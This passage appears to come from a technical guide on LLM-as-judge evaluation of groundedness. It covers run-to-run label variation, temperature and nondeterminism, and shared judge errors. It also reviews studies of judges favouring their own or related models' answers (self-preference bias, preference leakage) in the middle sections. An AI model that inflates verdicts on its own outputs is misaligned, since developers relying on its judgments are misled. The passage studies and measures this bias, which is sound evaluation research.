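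Labels that change between runs matter less for a system's overall score than for single items. Suppose a system makes 1,000 claims, and the judge passes 900 of them with probability 0.95 and the other 100 with probability 0.2. Two runs would disagree on about 118 claims, but the total numbers passed would usually be within about 20 of each other. The expected total also depends on the judge's settings, since a single run would pass about 875 claims on average, while a majority vote over very many runs would pass 900. Two systems' scores are therefore comparable only if the judge used the same temperature and number of runs for both.

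### When the judge reasons first

The softmax formula above describes a judge that answers immediately. Many judges write some reasoning first, and temperature then affects every token of it. The chance of a pass becomes

p = Σ P(r) × P(supported | r),

where the sum covers every line of reasoning r that the judge might write. By the time the judge reaches its verdict, the reasoning has often all but decided it. Most of the randomness then comes from which reasoning the judge happened to write.

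Lowering the temperature can reverse the verdict a judge returns most often. For example, a judge might choose among three lines of reasoning. The first has probability 0.4 and leads to "supported", while the other two have probability 0.3 each and lead to "unsupported". At a temperature of 1, the judge returns "unsupported" on 60% of runs, and a majority vote would usually return that label too. At a temperature of 0, it always follows the first line and returns "supported". Real reasoning branches at many tokens instead of one, but the most likely path still may not lead to the most likely verdict.

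The voting formulas still hold if p is the share of complete runs that end in "supported". But a developer now has to estimate p from repeated runs, because the probability of the verdict token in any one run applies only to the reasoning the judge wrote in that run.

### Three runs on the same summaries

The most direct evidence on repeated groundedness labels comes from Haldar and Hockenmaier. They tested three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 3 32B and a smaller model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The models labelled summaries in SummaC, a benchmark that combines six datasets and contains 5,212 test summaries. Each model labelled every summary "consistent" or "inconsistent" with its source in three separate runs, with the same prompt and a temperature of 0.6.

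Haldar and Hockenmaier used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the three runs agreed. They also compared human labels with the labels from a single run, from the majority of three runs, and from a run with sampling turned off, which is equivalent to a temperature of 0.

| | Llama 3.1 | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha across three runs | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Balanced accuracy, single run | 59.1% | 69.8% | 79.4% |
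| Standard deviation between runs | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Balanced accuracy, majority of three | 61.4% | 72.3% | 80.6% |
| Balanced accuracy, no sampling | 58.4% | 69.3% | 79.2% |

With two labels, chance disagreement can't be much above 50%, so these alphas mean that two runs disagreed on at most about 34% of summaries for Llama, 19% for DeepSeek and 11% for Qwen. When three runs split on a summary, two of the three pairs of runs disagree, so at most about 51%, 28% and 16% of summaries, respectively, can have received a split verdict.

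Haldar and Hockenmaier's results are weak evidence for their conclusion that turning sampling off hurts accuracy. All three models did slightly worse without sampling, but the losses compared with an average single run were 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 points, none larger than the standard deviation between ordinary runs. Even if sampling made no difference, all three results would shift in the same direction a quarter of the time.

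The gains from voting, between 1.2 and 2.5 points, are more convincing. For DeepSeek and Qwen, the majority label did better than the best of the three single runs. Even so, the gains are small compared with what voting could have achieved. If s is the share of items with a split verdict and q is the share of those on which the majority is right, voting adds

s × (2q − 1) / 3

to the accuracy of a single run. With a 16% split rate, Qwen would have gained about 5 points if the majority had always been right. Its gain of 1.2 points implies that the majority was right on roughly 61% of the split items. The same calculation gives about 63% for DeepSeek and 57% for Llama. These are rough figures, because they treat balanced accuracy as plain accuracy and use the highest possible split rates, and fewer splits would mean a higher q. But they suggest that when a judge wavers, it leans the wrong way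 on perhaps two items in five, and voting makes those labels worse.

The prompt also told the judges to count omitted key points as inconsistencies, although omissions don't affect groundedness. Judgments about which points are key may vary, so a prompt that asked only about support might have produced steadier labels. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or adding ten labelled examples didn't help. Qwen's alpha stayed between 0.78 and 0.79 with either change or both, and the other two models' alphas moved by less than 0.02.

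More runs didn't raise alpha either. This is expected, because alpha measures how much single runs agree with each other, and extra runs only make the estimate of that agreement more precise. A vote across ten runs should still be more stable than a vote across three.

### Repeated runs when judges compare answers

Two other studies tested repeated runs more thoroughly, but their judges chose the better answer instead of checking an answer against a source. Such choices seem less stable. When Haldar and Hockenmaier's three models compared chatbot answers, their alphas were 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, all lower than on SummaC. Groundedness labels may therefore vary less than the two studies suggest.

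In *The Coin Flip Judge*, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared the same pairs of answers to 29 questions, judging each pair 50 times at a temperature of 1 and 10 times at 0. The flip rate is the share of runs whose verdict differs from the most common one.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean flip rate at temperature 1 | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate at temperature 1 | 4.0% | 6.0% |
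| Questions with no flips at temperature 1 | 8 of 29 | 10 of 29 |
| Questions with a flip rate above 20% at temperature 1 | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Mean flip rate at temperature 0 | 2.8% | 7.9% |

The gap between mean and median shows that a minority of questions produced most of the flips. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, so ordinary comparisons would probably flip less often.

When the flip rate is 14%, two runs disagree more than 14% of the time. If every question had two possible verdicts and a flip rate of 14%, two runs would disagree on 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or 24%, of the questions.

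Sampling probably didn't cause all of the flips. The study shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, and GPT-4o-mini tended to favour whichever came first. A judge that always chose the first answer would flip about half the time under shuffling, even if it always gave the same output for the same prompt. On one question, GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 50% at a temperature of 0. Answer order can't affect a groundedness judge that reads one answer at a time.

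The study also measured how many runs are needed for a stable verdict. A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took three runs, and reaching 95% took 11. On the 15 least stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and 50 runs were not enough to reach 95%. These figures measure only reliability, because they compare the judge with its own majority verdict, which may be wrong.

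In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) measured a judge's accuracy on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which one of four answers to each question is known to be the best. The judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, and it was correct only if the best answer scored higher than the other three. In the ensemble condition, the researchers averaged eight of the judge's scores for each answer.

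For GPT-5.4, the accuracy of a single run stayed between 71% and 73% at every temperature. Li and colleagues also found that temperature mattered little in their comparison of grading scales. Averaging eight runs raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1% at a temperature of 0, and from 71.7% to 81.5% at a temperature of 1. The smaller gain at 0 makes sense, because the scores there are nearly identical and averaging them adds little information.

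Much of the gain comes from the test counting ties as errors. Single runs at a temperature of 1 ended in a tie on 20.4% of questions, but averages of eight scores tied on only 4.5%. If every tie had been between the best answer and one other, and a coin toss had settled it, accuracy would have been about 81.9% with one run and 83.8% with eight, a gain of only 2 points. That assumption is generous, because some ties would have involved only wrong answers, but it shows how much the scoring rule could matter. A majority vote on a yes-or-no groundedness label can't tie over an odd number of runs, so gains closer to the 1 to 2.5 points on SummaC seem more likely.

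Weaker judges gained more from repetition. Eight runs added 14.4 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 19.1 for GPT-5.4 nano. Eight runs of the mini model scored 79.2%, compared with 71.7% for one run of the full model, and cost about 1.2 times as much. Most of the gain came from the first three runs. Extra runs may be especially cheap for groundedness if the provider charges for the source document only once, because the document makes up most of the input.

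Lail and Markham also tested whether disagreement between runs reveals errors. The spread of a judge's scores separated right from wrong judgments with an AUC of about 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sending a human reviewer only the items on which runs disagree would therefore miss many errors, including every one that the judge makes consistently.

### The judge's temperature and the answering model's

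The answering model's temperature affects what the answer says, and so can change how many unsupported claims it contains, while the judge's temperature affects only how the judge labels a given answer.

Rerunning the whole system mixes variation in the model's answers with variation in the judge's labels. Suppose that a model gives a supported answer to a question 80% of the time, and that the judge passes supported answers with probability 0.9 and unsupported ones with probability 0.3. Two complete runs will produce different labels about 34% of the time. If the developer keeps the first answer and reruns only the judge, the labels will differ about 23% of the time. The other 11 or so points come from changes in the model's answer. To measure a judge's reliability, a developer should therefore save the answers and rerun only the judge.

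Published studies don't always make clear whether they varied the temperature of the judges or of the models being judged. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had three judges score the writing of 32 models at 11 temperatures between 0 and 1. For the two models they examined most closely, the average correlation between judges' scores for the same text fell from 0.70 at a temperature of 0 to 0.52 at 1. The paper's wording suggests that the judges' temperature changed, but it could also mean that the 32 models wrote new texts at each setting. In that case, the texts may have become harder to score consistently.

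The rankings of the 32 models barely changed, with an average correlation between judges of about 0.99 across all temperatures. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, found a similar pattern when a judge scored how much responses flattered the user. Across three temperatures, the correlation between the average score and the intended level of flattery stayed near 0.88, although the variation in scores for a single item grew about tenfold. Neither study tested groundedness, but both fit the earlier calculation, in which averages over many items can hold steady while single labels change a lot. Stable averages don't help someone choosing training examples by their labels, because each choice depends on a single label.

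### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same output

A judge at a temperature of 0 should in principle give the same output every time, but it often doesn't, as the remaining verdict flips in *The Coin Flip Judge* suggest. Lail and Markham's results are clearer evidence, because averaging eight runs raised accuracy by 4.6 points, which could not have happened if the runs had been identical.

One cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits might add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

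Computing a model's logits takes an enormous number of such additions, which a graphics processor splits into groups and performs in parallel. A provider usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to group the additions can depend on the size of the batch. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different logits depending on how busy the provider is.

These differences are tiny and matter only when the two most likely tokens are almost tied. But a judge that writes a paragraph of reasoning generates hundreds of tokens, and a near-tie at any of them can change which token is chosen. The model then continues from a different text, and its reasoning may reach a different verdict. A judge that writes only its verdict has far fewer chances to diverge.

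*The Coin Flip Judge* suggests batching, floating-point rounding and quantization (storing a model's numbers at lower precision) as causes of its remaining flips. Lail and Markham suggest rounding and the lack of a fixed random seed. Neither study tested its explanation. Providers can also change the software or hardware a model runs on without notice, which would alter the output even if every calculation were repeatable.

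To make inference deterministic, the server must perform the additions in the same order whatever else is in the batch. This loses some speed, because the fixed order won't be the fastest for every batch size. Processing one request at a time also removes the effect of other users' requests, but it leaves much of the processor idle. Both options generally require control of the server, so they are more practical for open-weight models than for a commercial service. Saving every label along with the judge's raw output is an easier way to make a published result reproducible. Others can then check the analysis, though the saved outputs don't show whether a new run would give the same labels.

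None of these measures makes the labels more accurate. A deterministic judge gives each borderline item the same label on every run, so its labels don't show how close the decision was.

### Models without a temperature setting

The usual advice to set a judge's temperature to 0 no longer works for many leading models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* allows a temperature setting only when reasoning effort, the control for how much a model reasons before replying, is "none". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* keeps this rule, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so their users can't set a temperature. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 return an error if a request sets a temperature other than the default.

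| Model | What happens if a script sets temperature to 0 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Works with reasoning effort "none"; otherwise an error |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Allowed only with reasoning effort "none" |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 5 | Error |
| Claude Sonnet 5 through OpenRouter | Ignored |

OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* states that the service, which passes requests on to many providers' models, will ignore the temperature setting for this model. A developer could use Claude 5 Sonnet as a judge through OpenRouter with the temperature set to 0, see no error, and mistakenly report that the labels were produced at that temperature.

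On the OpenAI models that still allow developers to set the temperature, they can't combine a temperature of 0 with reasoning. Log-probabilities, from which a developer could read p for a judge that answers immediately, are also unavailable with reasoning. Repeated runs are the main remaining way to find out how stable a reasoning judge's label is. People who run an open-weight model on their own hardware can still set any temperature.

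### Reasoning effort as the remaining control

Users of these models can still vary the prompt, the number of runs and the reasoning effort. More reasoning might make labels more consistent by correcting errors that would otherwise appear in some runs. It might also make labels less consistent by giving the judge more chances to reach a different verdict. Lail and Markham suggest that reasoning could reduce variation and so replace some repeated runs, but they switched it off throughout and did not test this.

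Kochelka and colleagues' test provides a little evidence on accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with human ratings about as well at low effort as at high effort, but that comparison doesn't measure whether high effort makes a judge more consistent from run to run.

A developer can check this by running the judge at least twice at each effort level on the same human-labelled answers and comparing flip rates, sensitivity and specificity. On Claude Opus 5, the output limit covers both the reasoning and the reply, so in this test a judge with a tight limit could run out of space before it writes a verdict. The resulting unreadable labels would make high effort look worse than it is.

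Effort settings also aren't equivalent across models. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort, whereas Claude Opus 5 defaulted to high, and the newer model tends to reason more at any given setting. A developer who upgrades the judge without specifying an effort level therefore changes both the model and its reasoning effort, and can't tell which one caused any change in the labels.

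## Whether judges favour their own answers

A judge with a self-preference bias rates its own answers, or those of its model family, higher than they deserve. Unlike prompts and decoding settings, this bias doesn't affect the judge's labels for every model's answers. It matters most when developers compare several models and one of them is also the judge.

### What counts as self-preference

A judge may give its own answers the highest score because they are the best. It is biased if it favours its own answers over other models' answers of equal quality. When labelling groundedness, a biased judge passes its own unsupported answers more often than other models' unsupported answers, or rejects its own supported answers less often than other models' supported answers.

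Here are invented results for two judges, each labelling 1,000 of its own answers and 1,000 from another model.

| | Judge's own answers | Other model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Truly supported | 900 | 700 |
| Truly unsupported | 100 | 300 |
| Passed by a fair judge | 810 + 30 = 840 | 630 + 90 = 720 |
| Passed by a biased judge | 810 + 60 = 870 | 630 + 90 = 720 |

Both judges pass 90% of supported answers. The fair judge passes 30% of unsupported answers, whoever wrote them, but still scores itself 12 points higher because more of its own answers are supported. The biased judge passes 60% of its own unsupported answers, which widens its lead to 15 points, so bias accounts for only 3 of those points. Telling the two judges apart requires human labels that show which answers are supported.

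Human labels don't fully settle whether a judge favours its own answers, because some unsupported answers are harder to spot than others. A strong model's mistakes may be so subtle that any judge would miss them.

### Groundedness judges scoring their own answers

The FACTS Grounding benchmark uses three models as judges and also ranks them. Jacovi and colleagues report that models rated their own outputs higher than other models' by a mean of 3.23%, presumably percentage points. The paper doesn't explain the calculation or compare these scores with human labels, so the figure may partly reflect real differences in quality.

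The published scores allow a fairer comparison. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that a judge passed, first for the public half of the benchmark and then for the private half. The scores a judge gave its own answers are in bold.

| Answers from | Judge: Gemini 1.5 Pro | Judge: GPT-4o | Judge: Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | **90.2 / 89.8** | 76.0 / 73.2 | 83.6 / 83.5 |
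| GPT-4o | 86.7 / 88.0 | **71.7 / 75.9** | 79.2 / 77.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.4 / 88.4 | 72.7 / 73.8 | **87.7 / 82.2** |

Every judge and every answering model appears once in bold and twice in plain type, so differences in the judges' strictness and the answers' quality cancel out when we compare the average bold score with the average plain one. The bold scores average 2.1 points higher on the public half and 1.9 points higher on the private half.

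The effect is small and inconsistent across judges. GPT-4o ranked its own answers last of the three on the public half and first on the private half. Claude ranked its own first on the public half and second on the private half. Each score has a margin of error of about two to three points.

Tamber and colleagues made a similar comparison with FaithJudge, which puts human-labelled answers based on the same source into the judge's prompt. Each of three models judged 511 of its own answers and 511 from each of the other two. The table shows how many answers each judge labelled as hallucinated.

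| Answers from | Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judge: o3-mini (high) | Judge: Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | **31** | 52 | 71 |
| o3-mini (high) | 29 | **64** | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72 | 105 | **110** |

Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked o3-mini first, o3-mini ranked Gemini first, and Llama ranked itself last. On average, a judge rejected 68.3 of its own answers and 70.5 of another model's, a difference of about 0.4 percentage points. The human labels in the prompt may have made the judges rely less on their own standards, so a prompt without them could produce more bias.

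### Tasks with known answers

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguished justified self-preference from bias by using tasks that could be marked objectively: maths problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and short programs. Each of eleven open-weight models compared its own answers with those of seven other models. It judged every pair in both orders, and contradictory choices counted as a tie.

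Better models chose their own answers more often, and that choice was usually right. On maths problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5 72B was right 96.6% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time.

Both figures can be true because the model was rarely wrong. Suppose the judge's own answer is correct on 960 of 1,000 such problems. If it chooses its own answer on all 960 and on 34 of the other 40, about 96.6% of those choices are correct, even though it fails to recognise 34 of its 40 mistakes.

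Harmful self-preference therefore occurs mainly on questions that the judge itself gets wrong. On the maths and knowledge questions, stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong they tended to favour their own answers more often.

However, the 86% figure has no control group. A model that can't solve a problem may also choose badly between two solutions that other models wrote.

### Replacing the judge's answer with another wrong one

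Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, and found other models whose answers to the same questions were also worse. The judge then compared one of these answers, its own or another model's, with the reference. Their null hypothesis is that the judge is no more likely to prefer its own worse answer to the reference than it is to prefer another model's.

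They applied this control to four earlier experiments, including the one by Chen and colleagues. These are some of the results:

| Judge and task | Chance of choosing its own worse answer | Chance of choosing another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, knowledge questions | 65% | 42% | +23 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, knowledge questions | 62% | 43% | +19 points |
| Gemma 2 27B, maths | 43% | 41% | +1 point |
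| GPT-4, news summaries | 49% | 67% | −18 points |

Across the experiments, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues attribute this share to the judge's uncertainty on hard questions. With the control applied, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

The average includes reductions of more than 100%, which occur when a judge favours the other model's bad answer over its own. These offset the results of judges with a clear bias. For Qwen2.5 72B, 31% to 40% of the measured self-preference remained on each of the three tasks from Chen and colleagues.

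The 89.6% also matches the average for the 50 experiments that didn't involve news summaries. The other four did, and summarizing news was the task closest to judging groundedness. In those four, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to choose a worse summary when it was their own than when another model wrote it. However, GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse, and choosing the better summary is a different task from checking one for unsupported claims.

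The control matches answers on whether they lost to the reference, but not on how bad they were. Roytburg and colleagues checked whether this mattered by using only answers that made the same mistake as the judge's own, and got similar but less precise results.

Even if a judge treats every author alike, its scores for itself can be too high. Suppose a judge passes 60% of wrong answers to questions it gets wrong itself, and 20% of wrong answers to other questions. All its own wrong answers are in the first group, so it passes 60% of them. If another model's wrong answers are split evenly between the two groups, the judge passes only 40% of those. The control would show no self-preference, but a developer comparing the two models would still get a distorted result.

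### Verdicts on single answers

A slight bias should affect a judge's choice between two answers more than its label for a single answer. If two answers are equally good, a slight preference for the judge's own style can decide between them, but it changes a yes-or-no label only if the answer was already near the cut-off.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had language models judge whether answers obeyed instructions that a program could verify, such as using no commas. The judges favoured their own answers much more strongly when they compared two answers than when they gave a verdict on each instruction.

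For the separate verdicts, the researchers divided a judge's false-pass rate on its own failures by its average false-pass rate on the failures of models from other families. A ratio above 1 indicates self-preference.

| Judge and task | False passes, own answers | False passes, other families | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 235B, instructions | 80.0% | 61.7% | 1.30 |
| GPT-5, instructions | 21.9% | 14.9% | 1.47 |
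| Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructions | 35.9% | 36.6% | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, code | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| GPT-5, code | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |

On instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference from 1 was statistically significant for only two. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on just 32 of its own failures, so its true ratio could be below 1.

The effect is much larger for code, where the judges had to predict whether a program would pass a given test. GPT-5's ratio is high partly because its programs fail in less obvious ways, which makes the failures harder to detect. But when Pombal and colleagues counted only tests that both GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet's programs had failed, GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to predict a pass for its own program as for Claude's.

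Most groundedness judgements are probably closer to the instruction checks, because the judge has the evidence in front of it. Checking a claim that requires several steps of inference from the source is more like the code task.

A gap in false passes changes a score more when more answers are unsupported. Qwen's 18-point gap on instructions would add 1.8 points to its own groundedness score if 10% of its answers were unsupported, and 5.5 points if 30% were.

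Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found that models clearly favoured their own answers when ranking, but the results for scoring were mixed. Eight models answered 620 questions from doctors, and each then ranked and scored all eight answers to every question. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did.

GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a scale of 0 to 5. It may give everyone low scores, which would lower its scores without changing its rankings. A bias measured from rankings therefore can't be converted into an expected rise in scores. Doctors had not finished checking the answers, so the study measures how far a judge differs from the other judges, not how accurate it is.

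It also gives examples of why a judge ranking its own answers above its rivals' isn't evidence of bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of its rivals', but the other judges ranked them highly too. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own above only 18.8% of its rivals', yet placed them slightly higher than the other judges did.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports no self-preference when judges scored single answers against a rubric. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each scored their own answers and the other's. Both gave Sonnet's answers slightly higher scores, by 0.012 when Luna judged and 0.003 when Sonnet did. The test covered only one model from each family, so it is weak evidence about judges in general.

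### Possible causes

One proposed cause of self-preference is that a judge recognises its own writing. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each answer. On code, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for programs that a judge correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for its other programs. This fits the explanation, but a judge may also be more likely to say it wrote a program that looks correct to it.

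Other evidence suggests that knowing which model wrote an answer matters little. When Ansari and colleagues labelled every answer with its model's name, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. If judges were deliberately favouring their own answers, the labels should have made that easier.

A second possible explanation is that judges favour any text that is familiar to them, including their own. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model, and a model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model. If familiarity explains the preference, a judge should not prefer its own text to equally familiar text from others.

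To test whether familiarity explains the bias, Pombal and colleagues grouped answers by perplexity, which is lower for more familiar text. In the most familiar quarter of answers, the ratio was 0.94 on instructions and 1.48 on code. Familiarity could therefore explain the small bias on instructions but not all of the bias on code. The researchers couldn't test unfamiliar text properly because the judges had written very little of it.

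The third explanation is that the judge repeats the mistake behind its answer. Suppose a model reads the leaflet that dates the Eiffel Tower's opening to 1899, but writes 1889 because it remembers that date from training. If it relies on that memory again when judging, it will pass the unsupported answer, whether the answer is its own or another model's.

This seems the best explanation for most of the effect. It fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the harm is concentrated where the judge fails the task, and Roytburg and colleagues' finding that judges vote similarly for other models' wrong answers. It would also explain why bias is so strong on code, where a judge that misunderstands the problem is likely to misjudge its own program in the same way. It doesn't explain why some judges, such as Qwen2.5 72B, still preferred their own wrong answers to other models'.

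Making the judge reason first might help it notice the mistake, but the evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found that, with the control in place, reasoning helped some judges but made Qwen models more biased. GPT-5's ratio on instructions was 1.71 at low reasoning effort and 1.60 at high effort, a negligible difference given the small number of failures.

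### Preference leakage between related models

A judge can also favour a model that learned from its answers. Developers often train a smaller "student" model on text written by a stronger model, and the student picks up some of the stronger model's habits. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses its title as a term for the inflated scores a student receives when the judge is related to the model that wrote the student's training data.

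In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each model's answers. The three original models then judged which of the trained copies gave better answers.

The preference leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across the two teachers. For example, if each judge gives its own student 62% of the wins and the other student 38%, each student's average is 50% and the score is 12/50, or 24%.

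The score fell as the judge became less closely related to the model that wrote the training data. These are the averages for Mistral students trained on answers from GPT-4o or Gemini, or from models derived from them:

| Relation between the judge and the training data's author | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Author trained on the judge's outputs, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Author trained on the judge's outputs, different prompts | 22.3% |
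| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Not every pair of teachers produced leakage. For the pair GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the leakage score was −0.1% for the Mistral students and 1.7% for the Qwen students.

The judges don't seem to have recognised their students' answers. When asked to identify them, the judges were right between 30% and 53% of the time, roughly what guessing would give or worse. But a small classifier trained to tell which of the three teachers a student had learned from was right 82% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of the teachers.

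Style appears to be one of those traces. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style while keeping the meaning, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was also lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as maths. Groundedness depends on what an answer asserts and not on its style, so a student's advantage should be smaller when the judge is assessing groundedness. However, these experiments only tested choices between two answers.

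### Using a judge from another family

The usual remedy is to choose a judge unrelated to any of the models under test. Switching to another model from the same family isn't enough. On the code task, GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to pass a failed answer from GPT-oss-120B, which belongs to the same family, as one from a model in another family.

A judge from a different model family can help check a suspicious ranking. On FACTS Grounding, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored highest on the public half when Gemini was the judge, but it also came first on both halves when GPT-4o was the judge. Its high position therefore doesn't depend on being judged by a model from its own family.

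A change in the result is harder to interpret. In Mohammadi's pilot, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost its lead over Llama 3.1 8B when Claude Sonnet 5.5 replaced Haiku as the judge. Haiku may have favoured its own answers, or it may have been too weak to notice the unsupported claims in them. Sonnet belongs to the same family as Haiku, so the pilot didn't test the usual remedy of using a judge from a different family.

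Changing the judge can also make the scores less sensitive to real differences. With the prompts chosen for FACTS Grounding, GPT-4o preserves about 51% of a true gap between models and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 38%. Suppose GPT-4o scores its own answers two points too high and Gemini favours neither model. If a rival truly leads GPT-4o by four points, GPT-4o's scores would show almost no lead, while Gemini's would show a lead of about 1.5 points. GPT-4o's scores would show more of the lead only if the true lead were more than about 15 points. For close comparisons, an unrelated judge can therefore be the better choice even if it is less accurate.

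An unrelated judge may be hard to find, because companies rarely disclose which models' outputs they trained on. A judge from another company may also have learned the same falsehoods as the model it judges, and its errors will then favour that model in much the same way.

Developers can test for self-preference directly by comparing a judge's false-pass rates on human-labelled answers from itself and from other models. This takes many unsupported answers. FaithBench has about 40 clearly unsupported summaries per model, so if a judge passes about half of them, its false-pass rate on its own summaries has a margin of error of roughly 15 points. Detecting a 10-point difference reliably would take about 400 unsupported answers from the judge and 400 from other models. If only one answer in ten is unsupported, people would have to label about 8,000 answers to find those 800.

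## Errors that different judges share

Developers can avoid a judge's bias towards its own model family by choosing one from a different family than the model being evaluated, and they can reduce random variation by averaging repeated runs. Neither method corrects a mistake that most judges make on most runs. Such mistakes also limit the benefit of a panel, in which several models judge the same answer and vote.

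### Near matches and fair inferences

A judge can overlook an unsupported detail at the end of a sentence, or give credit to a claim that merely shares a theme with the context, as GPT-4o sometimes did at TREC. A second judge given the same misleading sentence may make the same mistake. Splitting the sentence into claims should help a judge catch details at the end, but it won't stop a judge from accepting a claim that is only on topic.

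Judges also reject inferences that readers accept. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated one-sentence interpretations of interviews with maths teachers. In one excerpt the interviewer says "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and the interpretation describes the interviewer as astonished. Human raters gave the interpretation an average of 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because it added information "not explicitly stated". Under the "according to" test, the astonishment is a fair inference.

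The same judge gave full marks to an interpretation of "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay" as a description of extensive experience as an educator. The human raters gave it 2.22. Changing the cut-off can't fix both errors, because a stricter one would reject more fair inferences and a looser one would pass more near matches. Han and colleagues chose these examples from 60 items for their large score differences, and the human scores also covered nuance and coherence, so the examples don't show how common the errors are.

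### Outside knowledge in place of the context

Judges can also make the same errors when they rely on what they learned in training instead of the context. Models learn from much of the same public text, so several judges may have learned the same fact or the same common misconception.

*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' verdicts depend on the evidence they are given. The models checked claims from FEVER (which uses Wikipedia), SciFact (which uses research abstracts), Climate-FEVER and Check-COVID. For each claim, a model read a numbered list of sentences, answered "support", "refute" or "not enough info", and cited the sentences behind its verdict. The researchers then deleted the cited sentences and asked again, for four rounds.

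They used only claims that the full text supported or refuted, so a model that relies on the text should switch to "not enough info" once the evidence is gone. The table, calculated from the published scores, shows how often each model still gave the original correct verdict on FEVER.

| Model | Full text | After one deletion | After four deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 39% | 19% |
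| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 20% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83% | 27% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 47% | 27% |

The results after one deletion are weak evidence of outside knowledge. A page can state a fact more than once, and the models had cited only 65% to 70% of the sentences that annotators marked as evidence. A model that repeated its verdict may therefore have relied on a sentence that was still there. The results after four deletions are stronger but not conclusive, because models sometimes cited sentences that didn't exist, which left nothing to delete.

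The scores also combine "support" and "refute" verdicts. A groundedness judge that still answers "refute" after the evidence is removed correctly labels the claim unsupported. It gives a false pass only if it still answers "support" after the evidence is removed.

On SciFact, GPT-4o-mini gave the original verdict on under 1% of claims after four deletions. It may have memorized less from research abstracts than from Wikipedia, but a short abstract also has fewer relevant sentences to delete.

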